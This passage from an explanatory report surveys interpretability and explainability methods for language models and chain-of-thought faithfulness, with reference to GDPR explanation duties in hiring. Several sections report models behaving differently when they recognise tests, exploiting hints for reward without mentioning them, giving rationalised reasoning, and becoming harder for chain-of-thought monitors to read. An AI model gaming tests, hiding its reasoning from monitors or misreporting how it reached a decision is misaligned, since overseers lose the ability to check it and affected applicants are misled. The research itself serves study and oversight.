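The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises descriptions that use many features. In the example, the feature for French cities at strength 1 reconstructs (0.6, 0.8) exactly, with a penalty of λ. The features for law at 0.6 and cooking at 0.8 together also reconstruct it exactly, but with a penalty of 1.4λ, so training favours the single feature. The single feature is usually the right description, but a legal text about cooking would be misdescribed as being about French cities.

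Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is most active and label the feature. This produces a list of concepts present at one point in the model but does not explain how the model gets from one concept to the next.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses attribution graphs to fill this gap. Its paper *Circuit Tracing* introduces the method, and Lindsey's team applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They work as follows:

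1. Train a replacement for the model's neurons that reproduces their effect using features. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features across all layers.
2. Run a prompt through the original model. Wherever the replacement's activations differ from the original's, add an "error node" that makes up the difference. Copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, from the original.
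3. Calculate how strongly each feature influenced later features and the output, draw these influences as a graph, and delete the weak ones.
4. Label the remaining features and group related ones by hand.
5. Suppress or replace a group of features in the original model, and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

For example, the model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, as well as a shortcut. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, it named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, even though "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

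Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Nobody can interpret the error nodes. Because the method copies the model's attention patterns, a graph also cannot show why the model drew on one earlier word rather than another. Anthropic adds that some of the mechanisms in the graphs may be artefacts of the tools.

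The replacement can also reach the right output by a different route, such as going straight from Dallas to Austin where the original model goes through Texas. Lindsey's team call this "mechanistic unfaithfulness", and tests on the original model are meant to catch it. A missing feature is also hard to interpret. The team found that the model planned rhymes in advance in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model did not plan or the replacement had no feature for the planned word.

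### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the model itself simpler. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron that could have taken input from 2,048 channels (positions in a token's list of numbers) then takes input from only a few, so the model has less room to spread a concept across many channels.

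To test whether this helped, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a line of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it:

1. Give every node a switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a component reads from or writes to a channel.
2. Switch off as many nodes as possible by freezing each one at its average activation over the training data.
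3. Stop when the remaining circuit just reaches a loss of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted code about equally well. The researchers also ran the opposite test, switching off only the nodes in the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed. The circuit is therefore both sufficient and necessary for the task. Checking for both is much stricter than the testing most feature attributions undergo, but it is still imperfect because freezing a node at its average doesn't remove everything the node contributes.

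### Tracing one circuit

In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. After `print("hello`, for example, it should choose a double quotation mark. The circuit for this task works in two steps.

In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark. One, the detector, is positive for both single and double marks. The other, the classifier, is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.

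In a later layer, an attention component multiplies a number from the latest token (the query) by a number from each token so far (its key). The higher the product, the more the component copies from that token. The detector supplies the key, so the component copies the classifier's value mainly from the opening mark. The model then chooses a double mark if that value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

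Suppose the query is 1 and the keys are 0 for `print`, 5 for the opening mark and 0 for `hello`. The opening mark's share of the attention is

e⁵ / (e⁰ + e⁵ + e⁰) = 0.99

If the classifier's value is +1 for a double mark, the component passes on 0.99. For a single mark it passes on −0.99.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, which are nonzero weights. It faithfully and almost completely explains how the model performs this task, down to individual weights, but it doesn't cover other tasks. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections that its four main components have to the rest of the network, and some of its nodes also respond to other things in the training data.

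### Using a circuit to predict mistakes

A circuit for a harder task determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the tokens so far, and outputs two brackets if the average exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A simple list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.10, so the model closes it with one bracket. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.20, so the model closes it with two. But if the inner list grows and brings the total to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.10 and the model wrongly uses one. If a two-token comment containing a stray opening bracket comes before the simple list, the average rises to 2/12, or 0.17, and the model wrongly uses two.

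Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and then produced them in the model. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. An unfaithful account of the circuit would probably have predicted mistakes the model doesn't make, so few explanations of neural networks pass a test like this.

The researchers fully worked through circuits for only three tasks, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The bracket circuit's components have about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task in advance. A developer looking for unknown faults, like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model, would not have that knowledge.

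### What the simplicity costs

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability.

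Better algorithms could narrow the efficiency gap, but Gao's team doubt such models will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones. They rule out using the method to train the most capable models or to interpret them fully. By contrast, Caruana's pneumonia model was readable with almost no loss of accuracy.

One way around the cost is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. The researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing four-layer dense model. They then changed the sparse model's quote classifier from double to single and used a bridge to translate the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to choose a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest building bridges for narrow but important behaviour such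 as deception, though they have not shown that this works.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, examines individual weights instead of task-specific circuits, because one weight can play different roles in different circuits. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted on their own, which is not true of dense models. The tests used a sparse coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70m. The result makes it more plausible that people could interpret a sparse model without choosing a task first, but it does not reduce the compute such models need or make them larger.

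### A language model built around named concepts

The company Guide Labs has trained a far larger language model, with 8 billion parameters, under a different kind of constraint. According to its *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, every prediction has to pass through a module of human-interpretable concepts. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs claims that the model can trace every token it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand, and to its training data. The company trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens and claims that it performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data.

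This resembles the concept bottleneck models for X-rays, and it raises the same worry that information may bypass the named concepts. *Steerling-8B Demo*, a third-party demonstration, describes the model's internal state as a combination of known and unknown concepts, and Guide Labs' documentation also lists a small correction term. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of concepts that the company did not explicitly train the model to learn, including British spelling and the word "you" in six languages. Someone has to identify and label these concepts afterwards, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

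Suppose the model gives "fever" a score of 9.1 as the next token, with 5 coming from known concepts such as "infection", 4 from unknown concepts and 0.1 from the correction. If the contributions simply add up, this breakdown is faithful to the last step, like the breakdown of a pneumonia patient's risk. But the known concepts contribute only 55% of the score. The breakdown also leaves out most of the computation, in which the rest of the network determines that "infection" is present.

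A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. Guide Labs can reply that the text changes when users amplify or suppress a concept. That would show that the concept can affect the output, but not that it caused a particular sentence. A stricter test, following Gao's team, would freeze all the unknown concepts at their averages and check how well the model still writes, then do the same with the named concepts.

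The favourable results come from the company itself. Outsiders can run the released model and test its concepts, but they cannot easily check how much the concept module reduced performance because the release does not include the training code. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) claims that capability and interpretability improved together as training compute increased 1,000-fold. If that holds up, the trade-off in sparse models is not universal. But interpretability here means features such as better-separated concepts, which is a weaker standard than tracing a circuit weight by weight.

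### How far reverse-engineering can go

Gao's team eventually want to understand a model's computations completely, and Lindsey's team want to reverse-engineer models to judge whether they are fit for purpose. If either succeeded, an inspector could examine a language model much as an engineer examines a bridge.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up the goal of near-complete reverse-engineering of models in late 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes this goal as still "far out of reach", although the team doesn't rule out that others will achieve it with more time. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda, one of the field's founders, considers the most ambitious version of the goal probably dead. The team now starts from a specific safety problem and tries the simplest method first.

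One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately they reconstruct activations, but did not learn what a given level of accuracy was useful for. Contrary to the team's expectations, classifiers built on a few readable features mostly did not handle unfamiliar data better. Autoencoders remained useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

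The team's main example of the modest approach comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing tests found no harmful behaviour in this model because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers identified a direction in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. This exposed a serious flaw in the tests, though it did not explain how the model makes decisions. Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple method did better than more complex ones.

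Critics reply that useful science often starts without a clear application. One commenter on the team's post notes that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers judge every method by whether it beats simpler ones at a task, the methods they keep may not be the ones that produce understanding. This is a fair point about research strategy, but what people can do with existing models matters more for explainability requirements, and the results so far support DeepMind's caution. Gao's team themselves concede that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

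### Reading an ordinarily trained model

A method from July 2026 shows how much researchers can read without changing the training. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper by Anthropic researchers, introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of a model into words the model is disposed to say. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

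J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

where h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers for token t at that layer and h_final,t′ is the list for the same or a later token at the last layer. The derivative measures how a small change in the first list affects the second. E is the average over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying the activations by J_ℓ and applying the model's own final step produces a ranked list of words.

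The averaging removes effects that depend on one context. If a change in the activations raises the score for "spider" by 2, 1 and 3 in three contexts, the average is 2. If another change raises the score for "table" by 3 in one context and lowers it by 3 in another, the average is 0.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar unspoken step, such swaps produced the answer matching the new concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

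These directions account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, so most of what a model represents lies outside them. According to Anthropic's summary, a model without them can still speak fluently and recall simple facts. Another experiment shows how this could mislead someone reading the lens. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, and the lens displayed the name of the language during every task. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations, the model reported that a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

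"Spanish" was therefore visible in the lens during the continuation but did not determine it. A person who cited the lens to explain why the model wrote Spanish would give a plausible explanation that had failed a direct test. The lens can also miss information that the model uses. For example, the model broke lines of text at about the right width, which requires tracking their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens until someone asked for the count.

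Another limit is that the lens can identify only concepts that have a single token. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly unreadable. The researchers think it needs little enough compute to flag suspicious transcripts on a large scale. In a model trained to write malicious code, for example, it displayed "secretly" and "trick". The researchers do not claim that monitoring the lens is sufficient, because a well-practised harmful behaviour might never show up in its output. The method does not require access to Claude, since Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

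Developers can also use training to change what the lens shows. Researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that applied ethical principles to the task. In later tests without interruptions, words such as "ethical" and "truth" appeared in the lens more often. On transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug, the model's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Suppressing the new concepts raised the score to 0.22, so they accounted for most of the improvement on that test. Without this suppression test, the researchers could not have told whether the training had made the model more honest or had only added ethical words to the lens.

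### Which explanation duties this could meet

Suppose the retailer that ranked 200 job applicants had used a language model, and the applicant with the employment gap asked for an explanation under the GDPR. If attribution graphs worked for a quarter of the applications, as they did for a quarter of the prompts Lindsey's team tried, the retailer could explain about 50 rankings and would have little to tell the other 150 applicants. The share could well be lower, because a CV is much longer than a question about Dallas.

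The lens would be quicker, and might show "gap" or "unemployed" while the model processed her CV. But it would not show how many places the gap had moved her down the ranking, or whether the model had used the concept. A lender writing a refusal letter would have the same problem.

For both, changing the application and running the model again is still the more reliable check, but someone has to think of what to change. The lens could help with that, especially for inputs that nobody suspects.

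A provider could argue that the lens is now one of the available interpretation tools that Article 14 of the AI Act mentions. But a recruiter shown a list of words beside each score could easily miss the ones that indicated a fault, as clinicians mostly did with heat maps.

The methods are more useful to developers. The evaluation of Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest example, because it corrected a false result before the company could rely on it. Providers could include such findings in the testing records that the AI Act requires for general-purpose models.

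Sparse models come closest to allowing the complete and faithful account that a strict explainability requirement would demand. But so far researchers have produced such accounts only for choices such as which quotation mark to use, in models that complete short pieces of Python, and not for the kinds of decisions that applicants have a right to have explained.

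## The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A recruiter who uses such a model to rank job applicants might read, for instance, that an applicant "has the right qualifications but little recent experience". This text looks far more like an explanation than a list of words from the model's middle layers does. But the model generates the reasoning just as it generates the answer, and it can write a sensible paragraph that has little to do with how it ranked the applicant.

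### How the text arises

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) traces chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning to Wei and colleagues, who found that language models did much better on complex problems when a prompt led them to write out intermediate steps. Writing the steps helps because each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much a model can compute before it produces the next one. But each token it writes becomes input for later ones. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can write "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68", and then only has to add the two results.

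Developers now train models to reason in writing before they answer. OpenAI trains its o-series models to produce a long chain of thought using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes how, when the reward depends on the answer, training shapes the reasoning only indirectly, through what the reasoning contributes to the answer.

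People probably treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation anyway because it is in plain language, comes before the answer, and is available to the deployer without a separate tool. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) sampled 1,000 research papers that used written reasoning and estimated that 244 of them treated it as a way to make models interpretable. Among the papers on medical AI, 38% (16 of 42) did so.

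### Computing an answer and justifying one

*LLM CoTs remain monitorable*, a forum post, distinguishes reasoning as computation from reasoning as rationalisation. In the multiplication, the text carries the computation. If someone changed 340 to 350, a model that relied on the text would answer 418 instead of 408. The recruiter's sentence about recent experience might only justify the ranking. The model may have reacted to a gap in the applicant's employment as soon as it processed her CV, and would then have ranked her just as low without writing anything. A single chain of thought can contain both kinds of text.

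Researchers can tell faithful reasoning from unfaithful reasoning to some extent by altering it. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that also alters the reasoning, describes "silent corrections", where a model recovers from an error without saying so in the text. For example, a model working out 17 × 24 might be given the false step "17 × 20 = 350" and still answer 408. The answer is right, but the written steps don't show how the model reached it. The paper concludes that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning.

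### The hint test

The best-known test looks for influences that the reasoning leaves out:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is A".
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to A.
4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of cases where the reasoning mentions the hint, out of those where the hint changed the answer. Step 3 matters because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the professor's hint if the model ignored it.

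The method comes from a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they showed that suggested answers and patterns in the position of the right option changed models' answers on a set of difficult tasks, but the models' explanations never mentioned these influences.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised these rates modestly before they levelled off. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

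These rates are low, but *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that three reasoning models described the cues that had influenced them much more reliably than ordinary models such as GPT-4o. It also found evidence that reward models, which score outputs during training, make responses less faithful. *RFEval* reports that reinforcement learning can reduce faithfulness, because it rewards a correct answer even when the accompanying reasoning is incoherent. A model can reliably mention a cue and still not follow its own written steps, so this result is compatible with the reasoning models' advantage in describing cues.

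### Newer models

Young ran the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, several of them from late 2025 or early 2026. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had little effect, and two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

How often a model is found to mention a hint depends on the kind of hint and the method of counting. Young used two methods. In one, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched the reasoning for telltale words, and a panel of three models judged the cases where it found none.

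| Hint | Answers changed | Faithful, by Claude's judgement | Faithful, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer expected by the grading program | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer from an unauthorised source | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
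| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The results for the expert's opinion differ most, probably because a chain of thought can mention the professor and then argue for the same answer as if the professor had played no part. The keyword search counts this as faithful, but a judge looking for dependence on the hint may not.

Someone who reads only the final answer learns much less. In a rough keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in their answers about 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they recognised, though they may have left the hint out simply because nobody had asked them to explain themselves in their answers.

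A forum post from 2026, *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, covers thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family. Anthropic had written in several of its models' safety reports that hint-based tests no longer worked because recent models hardly used the hints. The post found that all thirty models still used hints, although newer Claude models followed them less often than older ones. The GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. All thirty models were more faithful when the hint was wrong than when it was right, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of that gap arose because models sometimes found the right answer unaided on a second try, and excluding those questions reduced it to 19 points.

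An automated research system ran these experiments, and the post's author is about 85% confident in the basic conclusions. The results for the newest models are also hard to compare with the rest, because the companies release only a summary of the reasoning. If a summary omits the hint, nobody outside the company can tell whether the full reasoning mentioned it.

The older figures do not look reliable either. Young measured a faithfulness rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with Anthropic's 39%, and thinks his more explicit hints partly explain the difference. The forum post also found R1 more faithful than Anthropic had. When its author replaced the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, with the much older Claude 3 Opus, the rate for the same transcripts fell close to Anthropic's. Without agreed labels for the transcripts, the author could not tell which judge was right. A faithfulness rate therefore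 means little unless the researchers also report the wording of the hints and the judge they used.

### What an omitted hint proves

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation runs through many components at once, so any written account of it has to leave things out. They took cases that had failed the hint test and replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. Where the answer changed, the chain of thought had contributed to it without mentioning the hint.

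They also had models answer each question many times. If n responses switch to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the probability that at least one of k responses mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of n. With the professor's hint, one small model reached nearly 90% at k = 16, while two others stayed below 50%. For hints in metadata or in marks beside the options, extra attempts made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many of the omissions about the professor were a matter of selection, since the models could and sometimes did mention the hint.

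This is a reasonable argument about what models are able to report, but it is little help to someone who receives only one explanation. If 10 of 100 responses mention the hint, the formula gives an 84% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will mention it. Each response still has a 90% chance of leaving out the reason for the answer.

### Tasks too hard to do without writing

Another reply is that the hints are too easy. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing out any steps, so there is little reason for the hint to appear in the text. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave three models maths problems that were too hard for them, together with clues to the answers. Some clues were as simple as the usual hints, but others took work to decipher. One was an email containing a brainteaser,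 followed by a reply saying that the target answer was 4 more than the brainteaser's solution.

The researchers first measured how well each model could decipher a clue without writing out its reasoning. For the clues that required written reasoning, they collected 21,272 responses and looked for any that neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of deciphering it. They found three possible cases.

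This is much better than 25%, but METR also used a more lenient standard. If a clue says that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2, a response passes if it works out 16 and then 23, even if it gives a false account of where the numbers came from. When the researchers required the reasoning to mention the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. The prompts also pushed models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

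There is good evidence that a model's written reasoning shows the steps the model could not have taken without writing them down. There is much less reason to trust it as a record of influences that can affect the answer without any written steps, such as a name, an age or an expert's opinion.

### Training for legible reasoning

Developers can also make the reasoning easier to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with primary-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They call a solution legible if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any mistake.

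Researchers first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower and less accurate than they had been with the model's solutions from before this training.

The researchers then trained two models together. A prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier scores how convincing they are:

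1. Train the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions, so that it scores the correct ones higher.
2. Assign the prover a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role and have it solve a separate set of problems.
3. Reward the helpful prover for solutions that are correct and convincing, and the sneaky prover for solutions that are incorrect and convincing.
4. Start both models afresh, add the latest solutions to the verifier's training data, and repeat.

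In the version that worked best, the reward depends on v, the verifier's score minus the average score for that problem. A solution with a positive v earns v if it fits the prover's role and −v if it does not. Any other solution earns −1. For example, a correct solution with a v of 0.8 earns the helpful prover 0.8, and an incorrect one with a v of 0.5 earns it −0.5. A correct solution that scores below average earns −1, so the helpful prover gains nothing from a correct solution that the verifier can't follow. Training on the sneaky prover's solutions teaches the next verifier to catch subtler mistakes.

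Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors checked its solutions more quickly and accurately. But the helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". By the end, the contractors could check its solutions about as well as those of the untrained model, which got far fewer problems right. They became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, though this result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws.

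The method worked when the verifier was trained with a thousandth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

The method needs problems with known answers, which maths has but hiring mostly lacks. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish legibility from explainability. Legibility lets a reader check whether a solution is correct, however the model found it. They suggest that a model could reason in whatever way works best and then write a separate proof for the reader. This suits maths, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. But a job applicant wants to know why the retailer rejected her, and a well-constructed argument for rejecting her would not explain that.

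### Rewarding faithfulness

Later work has tried to make the reasoning faithful as well as clear. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an attempt that used example prompts, further training and direct changes to activations. All three brought only marginal gains, which did not carry over to other benchmarks. Part of the difficulty is that a reward model receives only the text. One proposed remedy is to also give it information about the internal causes of the output.

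*Why2Speak* (2026) tested a reward based on behaviour. It trained models that could either act or abstain, and rewarded them according to how much their decisions depended on their written reasoning. Neither faithfulness nor the quantity the reward was meant to raise measurably improved, likely because a model can come to depend on having some text in front of it without depending on what the text says. Changing the random starting point of training also affected the results more than changing the reward did, so a single successful run would be weak evidence that the reward works.

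Rewarding a model's reasoning for how it looks can make the reasoning less informative about what the model is doing. OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 advise keeping such rewards away from the step-by-step reasoning by not showing it to automated graders, the models that score outputs during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI had accidentally let some graders see the reasoning while training recent models. It concluded that this had not made the reasoning less useful, and an outside reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with the analysis.

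### OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* measures monitorability, which it defines as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a monitor may be able to infer from a chain of thought that a model cheated on a test even without an explicit statement that it did. In the study, models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not seem to reduce monitorability much.

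The trend has since worsened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its reasoning is less likely to include incriminating information. The model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack. OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol overall. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

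Changes to a model's architecture could further reduce the role of the text. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before the model writes anything. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried mainly about future models, more than about Astra's own reasoning having become harder to monitor. They feared that other companies would take the design further, until models no longer needed to write out their steps in words. METR's encouraging result would then apply to fewer and fewer tasks.

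In November OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. OpenAI has also released datasets and code that let other developers run many of the same tests, although some of the tests use private data. The tests measure whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour, so a model could do well on them and still give job applicants incomplete reasons.

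### Whether it could meet the legal standard

In the Vienna phone contract case, the Court of Justice required an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data. A retailer that ranked applicants with a language model might want to meet this requirement by sending each applicant the paragraph the model wrote about them.

The retailer would first need to check whether the paragraph had affected the ranking. It could replace the paragraph with three dots, as Zaman and Srivastava did, and see whether the applicant's score changed. If the score stayed the same, the paragraph was not part of the procedure. If the score changed, the paragraph might still leave out something important. For example, if removing the employment gap from the CV raised the score, the retailer would need to check that the paragraph mentioned the gap. This second check is the hint test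 with the applicant's own data in place of the hint.

The Court said that companies need not describe every step, but it also required that people be able to understand which of their data the company used. The retailer could therefore hardly leave out an employment gap that kept an applicant out of the top 20, even if it argued that the omission only made the explanation incomplete.

The evidence on hard tasks helps the retailer only a little. If the model had to add up an applicant's experience across a dozen jobs, the written sum is probably how it got the total. But it can mark her down for a career break, or react to her age or name, without writing any steps. The reasoning is therefore least reliable about the influences an applicant would most want to challenge. If the retailer used one of the newest commercial models, it might also have only a summary of the reasoning to send.

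A safer design limits what the language model decides. Lyu and colleagues have a model translate a question into a short program, which a computer runs to get the answer. The retailer could have a model extract a few facts from each CV, such as months of relevant experience, and calculate the score from them with a fixed formula. The formula would be the actual scoring procedure, and anyone could redo the calculation. As with the concept scores for X-rays, somebody would still have to check that the extracted facts were right. As Young notes, the approach also doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that can't be written as a program, such as judging whether a cover letter is persuasive.

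## Models trained to report on their own workings

People can also ask a language model how it reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When asked how, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The attribution graph, which traces how features inside the model influence one another, showed a different procedure. One path estimated the sum at around 92, a parallel path used the final digits 6 and 9 to work out that the sum ends in 5, and the two together led to 95.

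Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic. Ordinary training never compares the model's explanations with the method it uses, so several research groups have tried to add that comparison.

### Training on answers that researchers can check

The basic method is to change something in a model's input or internals, record the effect, and train a model to predict or describe it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this with open models of about 8 billion parameters in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They call the model under study the target and the model that learns to describe it the explainer. In self-explanation, the explainer starts as a copy of the target. Training changes only the explainer, so the explainer describes an earlier version of itself.

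One of their three tasks turns the hint test for written reasoning into training data. The researchers recorded the target's answers with and without a line such as "Hint: The answer is B". They then showed the explainer the question with the hint, asked how the target's answer would change without it, and trained the explainer to give the recorded result, such as a change to C.

A copy of Qwen3-8B was trained on about 12,600 questions to predict how removing a hint would affect Qwen3-8B's answers. On 1,395 new questions, it predicted the result exactly 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for an untrained copy. Removing the hint changed the answer to two-thirds of the questions, but the untrained copy predicted a change only 8.6% of the time.

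The second task is to predict how changing the target model's activations affects its answer. The researchers ran the target on "Paris is the capital of", with a list of countries to choose from. They then replaced its activations for one token with those from "Rome is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer changed. The trained copy of Qwen predicted these results exactly in 64.0% of cases, compared with 5.0% for the untrained one.

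In the third task, the explainer received a feature found by a sparse autoencoder and had to say what it responds to, such as "city names" for a feature that is active on Tokyo, NYC and Paris. Another automated method had written the labels used as correct answers, and some of them were wrong. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had received the lowest possible score, and attributed about 27% to errors by the explainer and about 43% to bad labels. For example, one label mentioned technical computing terms for a feature that responds to phrases such as "rather than". The explainer had correctly described the feature as marking comparisons and contrasts. These results are encouraging for the explainer, but a developer who trains on faulty labels mostly rewards agreement with them.

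Training a model to predict the results of experiments is useful mainly because there can be too many experiments to run. If the retailer's ranking system reads 30 facts in a CV, there are more than a billion combinations of facts that could be removed, and a trained explainer could suggest which ones to test. The retailer would still have to run those tests before telling an applicant anything, because even on the hint task about one prediction in six was wrong. Li and colleagues likewise say that people should check such reports against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

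### Reporting how much each factor counted

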